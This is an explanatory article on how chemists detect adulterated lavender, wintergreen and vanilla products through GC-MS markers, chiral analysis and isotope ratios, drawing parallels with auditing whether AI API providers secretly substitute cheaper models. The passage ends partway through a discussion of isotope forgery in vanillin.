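# Chemical Fingerprinting of Adulterated Products, and Whether Similar Tests Could Verify AI Models and Their Training Data

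## What do authenticity tests examine, in a bottle or in an AI model?

Authenticity tests check whether a product matches its seller's claims. Chemists use them on oils, flavours, wine and honey, all of which a dishonest seller can mix with something cheaper. In the last few years, computer scientists have begun to build similar tests for AI models.

A shopping website sells a bottle labelled "pure lavender oil". The buyer finds that it smells of lavender, but this is weak evidence that the oil is pure. Flavornet, a database of odours, describes the smell of a single molecule in its *linalool* entry as "flower, lavender", and factories can make linalool without any plant. A customer who pays for a named AI model has a similar problem, because they send it questions over the internet and get text back. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a provider can answer some of the requests with a cheaper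 model while billing for the advertised one, and that no single answer reveals the switch.

Sellers in both trades can profit by substituting a cheaper product. *Lavandula × intermedia*, a review of the biology and chemistry of lavandin, reports that this hybrid relative of true lavender yields an oil with a similar composition and aroma that costs several times less. *KBF* (2026) describes the same incentive for companies that resell access to other firms' AI models, since they can charge for a flagship model and run a budget one.

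Some sellers appear to misdescribe their products. In May 2026 NOW, an American supplement maker that sells lavender oil itself, published tests of 28 lavender oils from Amazon. McEvoy (2026), in *Widespread Adulteration Detected in Amazon Lavender Essential Oil Offerings*, reports that three passed, including NOW's own brand. NOW judged eight of the oils separately because they made no explicit claim to be pure *Lavandula angustifolia*, the true lavender, so three of twenty is the fairer count. The product reviewer ConsumerLab gives the same figure in *Lavender Essential Oils* (2026). *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three resellers that claim to offer official AI models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5, and found evidence consistent with false claims at some of the addresses where the resellers answer requests.

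### Three questions that one label runs together

In CEN's *Food authenticity* (2024), a European standard that sets the field's vocabulary, authenticity means a match between a product's actual characteristics and the claims made about it. A mismatch can result from an accident, such as a labelling error, and a measurement alone cannot show whether the cause was error or fraud.

A label usually makes several claims at once, and it helps to separate them. Identity is whether the product is what the label names, modification is whether anyone has added something to it or altered it, and provenance is where each part of it came from. NOW's results show that these problems can occur together. Of the twenty oils, eleven looked like other lavender species, blends or lower-grade material, twelve contained diluents, and thirteen contained synthetic fragrance compounds or other substances foreign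 to lavender oil. Those 36 findings came from 17 failed bottles, so at least ten bottles failed on more than one count.

The answers can also differ for the same product. Oil that a farmer distils from lavandin and sells as lavender may be unmixed and fully documented back to the field, but it is still the wrong product. True lavender oil with added synthetic linalool comes from the right plant but is not pure. If unmixed Bulgarian lavender oil is labelled as French, only the claim about origin is false.

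Laboratories can answer some of the three questions more easily than others. CEN classes composition as a physically inherent characteristic of a food, and exact origin as one that is not physically inherent. Ulberth and Koeber (2025) explain in *Reference materials for food authentication* that a chemist can measure how much polyunsaturated fat a fish oil contains, but has to infer its geographical origin from something else that tends to vary with place.

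### How a laboratory takes an oil apart

The standard instrument for analyzing essential oils combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer, and is called GC-MS for short. The chromatograph separates the oil's molecules so that a chemist can study them individually. An essential oil contains dozens and often hundreds of different molecules, as St-Gelais explains in *The Highs and Lows of GC-MS in Essential Oil Analysis*.

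The chemist injects a small amount of oil into a hot inlet, where it turns to vapour, and a stream of gas carries the vapour through a long, very thin tube in an oven, called the column. The column used for FooDB's *GC-MS Spectrum* of linalool was 30 metres long and a quarter of a millimetre wide. Molecules that boil easily tend to come out early, while those that boil at higher temperatures or cling to the column's inner coating come out late. The time a compound takes is called its retention time. It varies with the equipment, so chemists often convert it to an index based on when a series of simple hydrocarbons comes out. Linalool has an index of 1100 on one common coating, so it comes out alongside the hydrocarbon with eleven carbon atoms in a row. Its index is 1537 on another coating in Flavornet's table. A match therefore counts only if both measurements were made on the same kind of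 column.

As each compound leaves the column, it enters the mass spectrometer, which gives the molecules an electric charge, usually breaking them into pieces. The machine sorts the charged pieces by their mass-to-charge ratio and counts them, about ten times a second.

The result is two kinds of graph. The chromatogram has time along the bottom and signal strength up the side, and each peak ideally stands for one compound. Clicking on a peak opens the mass spectrum recorded at that moment (Schaller, *GC-MS and LC-MS*), which has mass-to-charge ratio along the bottom and the relative abundance of each fragment up the side. LCGC's *Fundamentals of Benchtop Gas Chromatography–Mass Spectrometry Data Analysis and Terminology* (2025) uses the pesticide fenoxycarb as an example. The whole molecule, minus one electron, appears as a very small peak at 301, and its most common fragment appears as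 the tallest peak, at 255. Molecules of the same kind break in much the same way every time, so the pattern works as a fingerprint, and software can look it up in a library of known compounds.

The lookup can go wrong. St-Gelais notes that linalool may bring up linalyl anthranilate, a different compound, among the possible matches, and that some plant molecules are in no library because nobody has isolated them. LCGC advises accepting an identification when the library match, the retention time and a chemist's own reading of the fragments all agree. The percentages in a laboratory report are usually approximate too, because analysts find it convenient to treat a compound's share of the total signal as its share of the oil. Many prefer to take that signal from a simpler detector, which burns the compounds in a flame.

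GC-MS shows which molecules are in the oil and roughly how much of each. It cannot by itself distinguish natural linalool from synthetic linalool, because both have the same spectrum. To distinguish them, chemists look for marker compounds (traces that the synthesis leaves behind) or measure isotope ratios (the proportion of heavy to light atoms of an element).

### What there is to examine in an AI model

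A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. During training, a program runs the model on an enormous collection of text, the training data, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. After training, the weights determine how the model responds to any input. They don't include a list of the training texts. An oil still contains the molecules someone added to it, but a training text remains only through its effect on the weights, mixed in with the effects of everything else.

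Developers often take an existing model, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of examples. They may also shrink a finished model by quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. The name of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it works much like a label. It identifies a second-generation model with about nine billion weights, and "it" stands for instruction-tuned, meaning that Google fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. The model fills roughly 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 4.5 at 4 bits, so the 4-bit copy runs on cheaper hardware. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) includes replacing the original with the 4-bit copy as one of its test cases.

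The same three questions apply to AI models. A provider that advertises one model and runs another fails the test of identity. A provider that quietly runs the 4-bit copy is serving a modified version of the right model, and whether this breaks its agreement with customers depends on what it promised. Provenance concerns the model's developer. A company can release weights under its own name, and a provider can serve them exactly, while nobody outside the company knows that it started from a rival's base model or trained on books it had no licence to use.

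What a tester can examine depends on their access to the model. Most customers use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive replies. The weights stay on the provider's computers. A black-box test uses only the replies, while a white-box test examines the weights or the internal activity they produce when the model is working.

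A chemist with a bottle is closer to an auditor with white-box access to a model, because the chemist has the liquid itself and the seller can no longer change it. With an API, the provider controls each new answer. The rank-based paper warns that if an audit relies on unusual questions, a dishonest provider can learn to recognise them and send only those to the genuine model.

### Reference sets, thresholds and mistakes

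Chemists and AI auditors both compare a suspect product or model with a reference set of samples or models they know are genuine. They then test whether the suspect differs from the reference set more than genuine examples differ from one another.

Harnly (2025), in *One-class modeling for verification of botanical identity*, explains that testers need many reference samples of a plant, because genes, growing conditions and processing all change its chemistry. *Comparative Evaluation of the Essential Oil of the New Ukrainian Lavandula angustifolia* cites a survey in which linalool content ranged from 1 to 54% in true lavender oils and from 2 to 48% in lavandin oils, though figures under 20% were unusual. An oil with 35% linalool could be either, so testers also have to measure other compounds, such as camphor, which tends to be higher in lavandin. Even the official limits depend on where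 the plant grew. *Chemical Composition of the Essential Oil of the New Cultivars of Lavandula* found that the international standard sets only a minimum for lavandulol, a minor component, in oils of some origins and only a maximum in others.

A good reference set takes a long time to build. Ulberth and Koeber report that, for the European Union's wine databank, officials pick grapes from vineyards every year and have small batches of wine made from them, so that the origin of the reference wines is known.

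AI auditors can obtain a genuine reference sample more easily. If the developer has published the model's weights, they can download them and run a genuine copy. If not, they can use the developer's own API as the reference, as *KBF* does. But a genuine model's output also varies. Most services pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely words. Providers also add hidden standing instructions or penalise repetition. Two honest providers of the same model can therefore return noticeably different text, and a test that ignored this would wrongly flag one of them as fraudulent.

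So the tester needs a threshold. Harnly describes the usual approach: combine all the measurements into one number per sample, find the average and standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) for genuine samples, and flag any sample too far from that average, often by two or three standard deviations. A higher threshold flags fewer genuine samples but misses more adulterated ones. Suppose that the scores of genuine oils follow a bell curve, and that a certain kind of diluted oil scores three standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread. A threshold two standard deviations above the genuine average wrongly flags about 23 genuine oils in a thousand and misses 16% of the diluted ones. Raising it to three reduces the false accusations to about one in a thousand but misses half of the diluted oils. Reducing both errors at once requires a better measurement or more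 measurements.

Statisticians express the result for a single suspect item as a p-value, the probability that a genuine item would look at least as odd. The false positive rate is the share of all genuine items that the test wrongly flags. A tester who flags everything with a p-value below 0.05 should have a false positive rate of 5%, as long as the reference set covers the natural variation. If it does not, the true rate is higher, and the additional false positives fall on honest people with unusual products. St-Gelais worries about new growers whose oils differ only because of local conditions.

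A test can also miss real cases. Its power is the share of real cases it catches. *API-TAIL* reports both the false-alarm rate and the power of a test for AI services. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.069 across 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. When a substitute model wrote one answer in ten, the test's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 set-ups tried.

What a flagged sample can mean also depends on what is in the reference set. *Essential terminology and considerations for validation of non-targeted methods* uses olive oil as an example. A tester can collect only genuine olive oils and treat anything outside their range as suspect. This requires no knowledge of the fraud, but it tends to miss more adulterated oils and doesn't identify what is wrong with those it flags. The tester can also collect olive oils with, say, more than 15% seed oil and train the method to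 tell the two groups apart. This works well for that fraud but may fail for one not included in the training set. Harnly gives the example of a method trained only on ginkgo and echinacea, which would have to classify black cohosh as one or the other.

Even with a low false positive rate, most of a test's accusations can be wrong when fraud is rare. An American-led programme on botanical fraud, quoted in NutraIngredients' *NOW testing of lavender essential oil sold on Amazon yields ‘concerning’ results* (2026), puts adulteration of lavender oil at 25 to 90%, depending on the method and on what counts as adulteration. If 25% of a thousand oils were adulterated, a test with a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 80% would flag 200 bad oils and about 38 good ones, so roughly one accusation in six would be false. If only ten of the thousand were adulterated, the same test would flag eight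 of them and about 50 good ones, so roughly six accusations in seven would be false. Nobody knows which of these two rates is closer to the rate of fraud in the trade in AI models.

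## How does gas chromatography with mass spectrometry reveal a synthetic addition?

Natural and synthetic linalool have the same mass spectrum because their atoms are joined in the same order, so chemists must look for indirect evidence of a synthetic addition. Synthetic linalool usually contains impurities, and adding it to lavender oil changes the proportions of the oil's components. Half of it is also normally in a mirror-image form that lavender makes only in small amounts.

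### What synthesis leaves behind

An older way to make linalool starts from acetylene, a gas whose two carbon atoms share a triple bond. The manufacturer attaches acetylene to a larger molecule, which gives dehydrolinalool, and then adds hydrogen to turn the triple bond into the double bond of linalool. This reaction is hard to stop at exactly the right point. Some molecules take up no hydrogen and remain dehydrolinalool, while others take it up twice and become dihydrolinalool. Both boil at temperatures close to linalool's, so distillation does not remove them completely. *The Adulteration of Essential Oils* reports that neither compound occurs naturally in lavender oil. Finding either one there is good evidence that someone added synthetic linalool.

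Manufacturers make synthetic linalyl acetate, a copy of the other main component of lavender oil, from linalool. Any dihydrolinalool in the linalool can become dihydrolinalyl acetate. *Botanical Ingredient Forensics* (Gafner, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) lists both impurities among the by-products that indicate adulterated lavender oil.

St-Gelais describes dimethyl 4-hydroxyisophthalate as the marker for synthetic methyl salicylate, the molecule that makes up more than 98% of wintergreen oil. Distillers obtain the oil from the leaves of a shrub, while factories make methyl salicylate from phenol. They first combine phenol with carbon dioxide to get salicylic acid, but a few of the molecules pick up a second carbon dioxide and become 4-hydroxyisophthalic acid. Methanol then turns the salicylic acid into methyl salicylate and the unwanted acid into the marker compound.

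Chemists disagree about the marker's name. MilliporeSigma's *Methyl salicylate Related Compound A*, a catalogue page for an official reference standard, uses the same name as St-Gelais. Gafner and colleagues call the marker dimethyl 2-hydroxyterephthalate, which has the same formula but has one side group at a different position on the ring. St-Gelais's name is probably right, because phenol normally takes up carbon dioxide next to its oxygen atom or directly opposite it, and that leads to the isophthalate rather than the terephthalate.

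Ojha, Poudel and colleagues (2022), in *Volatile Constituent Analysis of Wintergreen Essential Oil*, found 0.29% of the marker in a commercial synthetic methyl salicylate and none in natural wintergreen oil. When they mixed synthetic material into the natural oil, the marker reached 0.07% at 20% synthetic and 0.21% at 50%. Methyl salicylate, the main component, stayed at about 99.5% throughout, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the addition. The marker readings are somewhat higher than simple dilution predicts (half of 0.29% is about 0.15%), so they are better evidence that someone added synthetic material than of how much.

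The amount of marker also depends on the raw material. When the same chemists made methyl salicylate from laboratory-grade salicylic acid, they found less than 0.01%. This makes sense because the impurity forms during production of the acid, and purifying the acid removes most of it before the last step.

A missing marker is therefore weak evidence that an oil is natural. Take sweet birch oil, which is also almost entirely methyl salicylate. *Authentication and Market Survey of Sweet Birch (Betula lenta L.) Essential Oil* (Dosoky, Poudel and Satyal, 2022) compared 21 authentic oils with 27 commercial ones and found the synthetic marker in only six of the commercial oils. But none of the 27 contained any of the four minor compounds that were present in every authentic birch oil and that wintergreen oil lacks. Ten contained vitispirane, a minor component of wintergreen oil, so some sellers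 had probably bottled wintergreen as birch.

Natural markers have weaknesses too. A fraudster may be able to buy them. Dosoky and colleagues, who work for the essential oil company dōTERRA, say that a good natural marker should be unavailable or too expensive to buy, present in every authentic sample, and exclusive to the species. Guaiacol, one of their four markers, hardly meets the first condition, because manufacturers produce it in bulk as a raw material for synthetic vanillin. The authentic oils all came from Pennsylvania, and many contained only traces of the markers. A genuine oil from another region might lack one of the four, though it is hard to believe that 27 genuine oils would lack all of them.

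### How small an addition can a marker reveal?

The concentration of a marker in an adulterated oil is its concentration in the synthetic material multiplied by that material's share of the oil. For example, if synthetic linalool contains 0.5% dihydrolinalool and makes up 10% of the finished oil, the oil contains 0.05% dihydrolinalool. According to St-Gelais, most routine analyses have a cutoff somewhere between 0.01 and 0.05% of the sample, so some laboratories would find the marker and others might not. If the fraudster buys linalool with a tenth as much dihydrolinalool, the oil contains only 0.005%, and a routine analysis misses it.

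Dividing a laboratory's floor by the marker content of the adulterant gives the smallest addition that the laboratory can detect:

| Marker in the synthetic material | Smallest detectable addition, floor of 0.01% | Smallest detectable addition, floor of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (illustrative) | 2% of the oil | 10% of the oil |
| 0.29% (commercial methyl salicylate, Ojha and colleagues) | 3.4% | 17% |
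| 0.05% (illustrative, ten times purer) | 20% | 100% |

A laboratory can detect smaller amounts of a known marker by setting the mass spectrometer to count only a few of the fragments the marker produces, which leaves more time to count each one. Casabianca and Jame, in *Analyse des contrefaçons dans les produits naturels et biosourcés*, do this with cinnamon oil. Factories make the oil's main component, cinnamaldehyde, by joining acetaldehyde to benzaldehyde, and occasionally a second acetaldehyde joins on. The chemists monitor the resulting by-product at three masses (158, 129 and 128) and treat a signal at the right retention time as proof of adulteration.

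APRC's *Marker Formation in Synthetic Methyl Salicylate* (2024), from a laboratory that tests essential oils, suggests that a proper search for the marker may reveal additions of less than 1% in wintergreen oil. If the synthetic material contained 0.29% marker, as in Ojha's sample, an addition that small would leave less than 0.003% marker in the oil, which is well below the routine floor.

Targeted searches work only for markers that chemists already know, and manufacturers change their methods. *The Adulteration of Essential Oils* notes that a newer process makes cleaner linalool from α-pinene, a component of turpentine, and that this linalool is harder to detect. Cheaper grades with the old impurities are still in use, so the marker test tends to catch the fraudsters who spend the least. Gafner and colleagues report that some fraudsters have sent fake ingredients to contract laboratories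 to find out beforehand whether the tests would detect them.

### Comparing the whole profile

A chemist who finds no marker can still check whether the oil's components occur in natural proportions. The simplest way is to compare them with the ranges in an official standard, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the European Pharmacopoeia, which sets quality standards for medicines in Europe. The pharmacopoeia allows lavender oil to contain 20 to 45% linalool and 25 to 47% linalyl acetate. These ranges have to be wide because genuine oils vary so much, so an adulterated oil can still fall within them.

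Capetti, Marengo and colleagues (2021), in *Adulteration of Essential Oils*, took a genuine lavender oil with 30% linalool and 35% linalyl acetate and added synthetic versions of both, at 27% each. The resulting oil had 38.8% linalool and 42.8% linalyl acetate, still within the official ranges. The ratio between the two barely changed because the chemists had added both. But the combined share of all the other components fell from 35% to about 18%.

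This oil would have failed a test against a narrower reference set. Capetti and colleagues analysed 20 genuine batches, which contained at most 33.0% linalool and 40.7% linalyl acetate. But all 20 came from one Italian supplier, so a genuine oil from elsewhere could easily fall outside their range.

Looking at more components helps, and statistical methods can combine them. *A novel approach for lavender essential oil authentication and quality assessment* (2021) analyzed 72 lavender oils and proposed a single score, the Q-Index. It uses 14 marker compounds and trans-furano-linalool oxide acetate, which indicates added synthetic material. All the authentic oils scored above 100, and the adulterated or poor-quality ones scored below. The study checked the scores with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which identifies molecules by how their atoms respond to a magnetic field. The two methods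 largely agreed, but the Q-Index was more sensitive to synthetic additions.

This is the better designed of the two lavender studies, but markers separate the oils that chemists used to choose them more cleanly than they separate new oils. A low score is also ambiguous, because a badly made but unadulterated oil can score below 100.

In the other, much smaller study, *Uncovering adulteration and quality variations in commercial lavender essential oils*, Abouelela, El-Taher and colleagues (2026) bought four brands of lavender oil in Cairo and analysed three samples of each. They identified 54 compounds and compared the levels of linalool and linalyl acetate with the ISO ranges, which they give as 20 to 45% and 25 to 46% respectively. Two oils came close to or within both ranges. The other two fell short, with 18.6% and 10.9% linalool, and the paper concludes that they had probably been diluted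 or mixed with additives.

Abouelela and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which turns the dozens of percentages for each sample into a position on a map, with similar samples close together. One brand landed far from the other three. They then used a second method, which is given the brand of every sample and finds the combination of compounds that best separates the brands. With 54 compounds and only 12 samples, such a combination is easy to find. The study does not report testing an authentic lavender oil for comparison, so the maps can show that the brands differ but not which is genuine.

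Some of the individual findings are also less certain than they look. The paper reports that the brand that stood apart contained 16.2% 2,4-pentanediol, a solvent, and 0.05% dihydrolinalool, the marker for synthetic linalool. It gives dihydrolinalool a retention index of 1092, close to linalool's, so the two should come out at about the same time. But the peak came out five minutes after linalool, and also after linalyl acetate, which has an index of 1272, so the software probably matched the wrong compound. The solvent has a similar mismatch and may be dipropylene glycol, which the paper's statistical plots also associate with this brand. Either solvent would be foreign to lavender oil, so its presence is still evidence of adulteration, even if the marker was misidentified.

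The paper reports that another brand averaged 12.08% oleyl acetate, a fatty compound, with a standard deviation of 20.92. Three samples would give exactly these figures if one contained about 36% and the other two contained none. A seller might have diluted one bottle, or one run might have been contaminated.

The oil with the most linalool and linalyl acetate, which the paper describes as close to the standard, contained 7.6% camphor, although the pharmacopoeia allows only 1.2%. It also contained 9% gardenol, a honey-scented flavouring. The camphor could come from lavandin, but *Current Trends for Lavender (Lavandula angustifolia Mill.) Crops and Products* points out that a distiller can also raise the camphor content by putting too many lavender leaves in the still with the flowers. An odd profile often has an innocent explanation like this, but the presence of dihydrolinalool does not.

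Profiles also miss dilution with vegetable oil, one of the crudest frauds. Vegetable oil is so heavy that it produced no peaks in Capetti's chromatograms, and the reported percentages are shares of the peaks, so dilution doesn't change them. One lavender oil from a shop had normal percentages but left a translucent spot on filter paper after 24 hours. Capetti and colleagues then measured its linalool by weight and found 14.5 grams in 100 grams of oil, compared with 23.4 in a genuine one. They estimated that 40 to 50% of the bottle was vegetable oil.

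### Mirror-image molecules

Linalool exists in two forms, called enantiomers, that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. They are labeled R and S. An ordinary column cannot separate them, and they produce the same mass spectrum. Plants make linalool with enzymes, which have a handedness of their own and usually produce much more of one form than the other. Most factory reactions produce equal amounts of both, called a racemic mixture.

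The chemist separates the two forms with a chiral column. Its coating contains modified cyclodextrins, ring-shaped sugar molecules that exist in only one of their two possible mirror-image versions. One form of linalool fits them slightly better and so leaves the column a little later, which lets the chemist measure the two peaks separately.

Suppose that 2% of the linalool in a genuine lavender oil is the S form, and a fraudster replaces a tenth of the linalool with a racemic synthetic version. The remaining nine tenths contribute 0.9 × 2% = 1.8%, and the synthetic tenth contributes 0.1 × 50% = 5%. The S share rises to 6.8%, more than three times the original, although the total amount of linalool has not changed.

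Whether a laboratory would flag this oil depends on how much genuine oils vary. The pharmacopoeia accepts up to 12% S-linalool, so the oil passes. Casabianca and Jame calculated a stricter limit from 250 certified lavender oils. They assumed a bell curve and set the limit three standard deviations from the average, so at least 91.7% of the linalool should be the R form and at most 8.3% the S form. The oil passes this test too. Starting with linalool that is 2% S, the fraudster could replace about 13% of it before reaching the stricter limit and about 21% before reaching the official one.

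Linalyl acetate is a much more sensitive marker. In genuine lavender oil, only about 0.6% of it is the S form, and the pharmacopoeia's limit is 1%. Replacing 1% of the acetate with a racemic synthetic would raise the S share to about 1.1%. Measuring the acetate doesn't help if the fraudster adds only linalool.

Larger additions are easy to detect. Capetti and colleagues bought a lavender oil with 39.2% linalool and 42.9% linalyl acetate. Both figures were within the official ranges and almost the same as in the oil they had adulterated themselves. On the chiral column, 33.6% of the linalool and 19.6% of the linalyl acetate was the S form. If the additions were racemic and the original oil was typical, about 63% of the linalool and 38% of the acetate were synthetic.

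Unadulterated oils can also fail the test. *The Adulteration of Essential Oils* reports that S-linalool is usually below 5% in lavender oil but can reach 15% if the distiller boils the plants in water for a very long time. Casabianca and Jame add that linalool slowly turns into a mixture of both forms in acidic water, such as lavender water. A result of 10% could therefore mean that someone added synthetic linalool or distilled the plants for too long. In some plants, including rosewood and geranium, the natural linalool may be racemic, so the test is useless for finding synthetic linalool in their oils.

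A fraudster can also avoid detection by using linalool from another plant. Ho leaf oil, from a relative of cinnamon, contains linalool that is 96.2% R. If it supplied a tenth of the linalool in the example above, the S share would rise only from 2% to about 2.2%.

Synthetic additions are even harder to detect in wintergreen oil, because its main component, methyl salicylate, has no mirror-image form. Ojha and colleagues examined the minor components instead, but found that the natural linalool in wintergreen is nearly racemic. They also made a batch of methyl salicylate from aspirin tablets and found none of the usual marker in it. The batch contained 0.31% ethyl salicylate, which is common in the natural oil, but also 0.34% ethyl methyl phthalate, which does not appear in their natural oils, so a wide enough search might still have raised suspicion. If a manufacturer removed that impurity,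 GC-MS would have very little left to detect. Ojha and colleagues recommend adding a carbon-14 test, which can show whether the oil's carbon came from a living plant or from petroleum.

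## Can isotopes show where a molecule came from, and can they be forged?

A carbon-14 test works even when a synthetic product contains no telltale impurity, because it relies on isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. Almost 99% of carbon is carbon-12, about 1% is the heavier carbon-13, and roughly one atom in a trillion is carbon-14, which is radioactive. The proportions differ slightly between petroleum and plants, and between different kinds of plant. Most of these differences remain when a manufacturer turns the raw material into a flavouring.

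Vanillin, the main flavour molecule of vanilla, is one of the substances chemists have studied most in this way. It occurs in the seed pods of a tropical orchid, but factories also make it from petroleum, wood, cloves, rice and sugar. Synthetic vanillin costs $10 to $20 a kilogram and natural vanilla $1,250 to $4,400, according to Chen, Khatri and colleagues (2025) in *Authentic Aroma and Compound-Specific Isotope Ratios (δ13C, δ2H) Profiles of Vanilla Pods*.

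The chemist Roald Hoffmann describes one result of this price gap in his essay *Plain Vanilla*. Someone in France added up the vanillin in dairy products labelled natural and found ten times as much as the country's imported pods contained. Most of it must have come from another source, but the trade figures could not show which products were mislabelled.

### Why vanilla contains more carbon-13 than most plants

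The ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12 varies very little. *From Waste to Value*, a review of ways to make vanillin from wood, puts it at about 0.0112 in natural materials, with only the last digit changing. Chemists therefore report how far a sample's ratio, R, is from the ratio of an agreed standard, in parts per thousand:

δ13C = (R of the sample ÷ R of the standard − 1) × 1000

Vanillin with a δ13C of −20‰ has a ratio 2% below the standard's, and vanillin at −30‰ has one 3% below. The two differ by about one carbon atom in 9,000.

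To measure the carbon isotope ratio, a chemist burns the vanillin to carbon dioxide and counts the heavier and lighter molecules with a mass spectrometer. A mixed sample first goes through a gas chromatograph. When Chen and colleagues measured the same vanillin solution 15 times, the standard deviation was only 0.2‰.

The differences between plants come from photosynthesis. Carbon dioxide in the air has a δ13C of about −8.5‰, according to Perini, Pianezze and Bontempo in *Stable Isotope Ratio Mass Spectrometry and Site-Specific Natural Isotope Fractionation-Nuclear Magnetic Resonance*. About 85% of plants, called C3 plants, capture the gas directly with the enzyme RuBisCO, which reacts slightly faster with molecules containing carbon-12. Those molecules also diffuse into the leaf slightly faster. C3 plants therefore end up with less carbon-13 than the air, with a δ13C usually between −30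 and −23‰.

Corn and sugar cane are C4 plants. They capture carbon dioxide with a different enzyme and release it in inner cells, where RuBisCO turns it into sugar. Little of the gas escapes from these cells, so RuBisCO uses most of the heavy molecules along with the light ones. The carbon isotope values of C4 plants usually fall between −14 and −12‰.

The vanilla orchid is one of the CAM plants, which are adapted to dry conditions. They open their pores at night and store carbon as an acid, then close their pores during the day and use the stored carbon. Their carbon isotope values are usually above −22‰, and some overlap with those of C4 plants.

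The table shows how these differences carry over into vanillin. It also gives δ2H, the same kind of measure for deuterium, the heavy isotope of hydrogen. The glucose figure comes from Chen and colleagues, and the others come from Perini and colleagues.

| Raw material of the vanillin | δ13C (‰) | δ2H (‰) |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla pods | −22.2 to −14.6 | −115 to −3 |
| Guaiacol from petroleum | −36.2 to −27.4 | +38 to +104 |
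| Lignin from wood | −29.5 to −26.5 | −204 to −169 |
| Eugenol, found in cloves | −36.9 to −29.9 | −91 to −75 |
| Ferulic acid from rice | −37.9 to −35.1 | −176 to −168 |
| Ferulic acid from corn | −19.9 to −19.0 | not given |
| Glucose | about −12.5 | not given |

Chen and colleagues give a slightly wider range for petroleum and lignin together, −36.2 to −24.9‰, but its upper end is still almost 3‰ below the range for pods.

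Vanillin from vanilla pods is a favourable case because vanilla is a CAM plant. Most flavour plants are C3 plants, whose carbon is much closer to that of petroleum (δ13C of −35 to −19‰), so carbon isotopes distinguish natural from synthetic molecules less well. *Authenticity Assessment of (E)-Cinnamic Acid, Vanillin, and Benzoic Acid* examined vanillin from Sumatra benzoin balsam, a tree resin. The natural vanillin had a δ13C of −30.6 to −29.9‰ and the synthetic vanillin −29.0 to −27.8‰, so a test based on the range for vanilla pods would have rejected both. Hydrogen isotopes separated them clearly, with δ2H values of −69 to −28‰ for the natural samples and +42 to +83‰ for the synthetic ones.

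### What carbon-14 adds

Cosmic rays create carbon-14 in the upper atmosphere, and living plants absorb it. Once a plant dies, it takes in no more, and half of what remains decays every 5,730 years. After 57,300 years, only about a thousandth is left. Petroleum formed millions of years ago, so it contains practically none. Hoffmann points out that natural vanillin is therefore very slightly radioactive, while vanillin made from petroleum is not.

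Laboratories report carbon-14 as a percentage of the level in modern plants. *Application of Stable Isotope and Radioactive 14C Techniques in Vanillin Traceability* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports values of 99.1 to 100.8% for four samples of vanillin made from clove oil. Fresh plant material is always close to 100% and petroleum is always close to zero, so a sample containing 30% petroleum vanillin would measure about 70%. Carbon-14 therefore measures dilution much more directly than carbon-13. Perini and colleagues note that carbon-14 testing is expensive because only a few laboratories in the world have the equipment.

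Carbon-14 usually cannot distinguish one plant source from another. For example, vanillin from rice has about as much of it as vanillin from vanilla pods. Wood is a partial exception, because nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s raised the atmosphere's carbon-14 level, which has been falling since. A tree felled today still contains carbon from the decades when the level was higher. Culp and Prasad used unusually high carbon-14 to trace some commercial vanillin to wood (*Present-Day Radiocarbon Content of Select Flavoring Compounds Reveals Vanillin Production Pathway*, 2013).

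### How much synthetic vanillin fits inside the natural range?

A mixture's δ13C is the average of its ingredients' values, weighted by how much of each it contains. If f is the synthetic share of the vanillin, then

δ(mix) = f × δ(synthetic) + (1 − f) × δ(natural)

Suppose a fraudster replaces 30% of a batch of natural vanillin at −17‰ with synthetic vanillin at −30‰. The mixture is at 0.3 × (−30) + 0.7 × (−17) = −20.9‰, well inside the range for pods, so it passes. The fraudster could replace 40% before reaching the range's lower limit of −22.2‰.

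The instrument could easily detect a change of 4‰, but the tester doesn't know what the value was before the fraud, so more precision would not help. Knowing the species of the pods does help. A value of −17‰ is typical of Tahitian vanilla, *Vanilla tahitensis*, for which Perini and colleagues give a range of −19.7 to −14.6‰. If the label names that species, the mixture at −20.9‰ fails. If it just says "vanilla", the mixture could be *Vanilla planifolia*, the species most growers sell, whose values range from −22.2 to −17.8‰. A fraudster who started with *planifolia* vanillin at −20‰ could replace only 22% of it before reaching the limit.

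The equation also works for hydrogen, and it helps in judging how sensitive a test is. In the benzoin study, chemists added synthetic vanillin to a balsam at 5, 2.5 and 0.5%. Even the smallest addition brought the δ2H of the vanillin to at least +13‰, far above the natural samples. But the 0.5% seems to be a share of the whole balsam, which contains little vanillin of its own. For the vanillin to reach +13‰, about a third of it or more would have to be synthetic.

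### Adding the missing isotopes

In 1979 Hoffman and Salb (not the Hoffmann of the essay) published a carbon-isotope test for vanillin. Such tests worked well for detecting undiluted vanillin from petroleum or wood. By Hoffmann's account, inspectors also found that most of the suspect vanillin was not radioactive, and they warned the companies. The forgers then began adding small amounts of synthetic vanillin labelled with carbon-14 and carbon-13.

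Forgers needed very little isotopically labelled material. Chemists can buy ingredients in which nearly every atom at one position in the molecule is carbon-13. To raise the δ13C of a kilogram of vanillin from −30 to −20‰, a forger needs to add only about 0.9 grams of vanillin labelled at one position. Faking the carbon-14 level takes far less labelled vanillin, because natural vanillin contains so little carbon-14. Around ten billionths of a gram of vanillin with one carbon-14 atom in every molecule would bring a kilogram made from petroleum up to the modern level. The forger would have to measure the dose carefully, since too much carbon-14 would look as suspicious as none.

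This forgery's weakness is the location of the added carbon-13. A vanillin molecule has eight carbon atoms: six in a ring, one in an aldehyde group and one in a methoxyl group (a carbon with three hydrogens, or CH3, attached to the ring through an oxygen). In vanillin from a plant, carbon-13 occurs at all eight positions. Hoffmann says the forgers put the added carbon-13 in a single CH3 group because that was cheapest. Vanillin's only CH3 group is in the methoxyl group.

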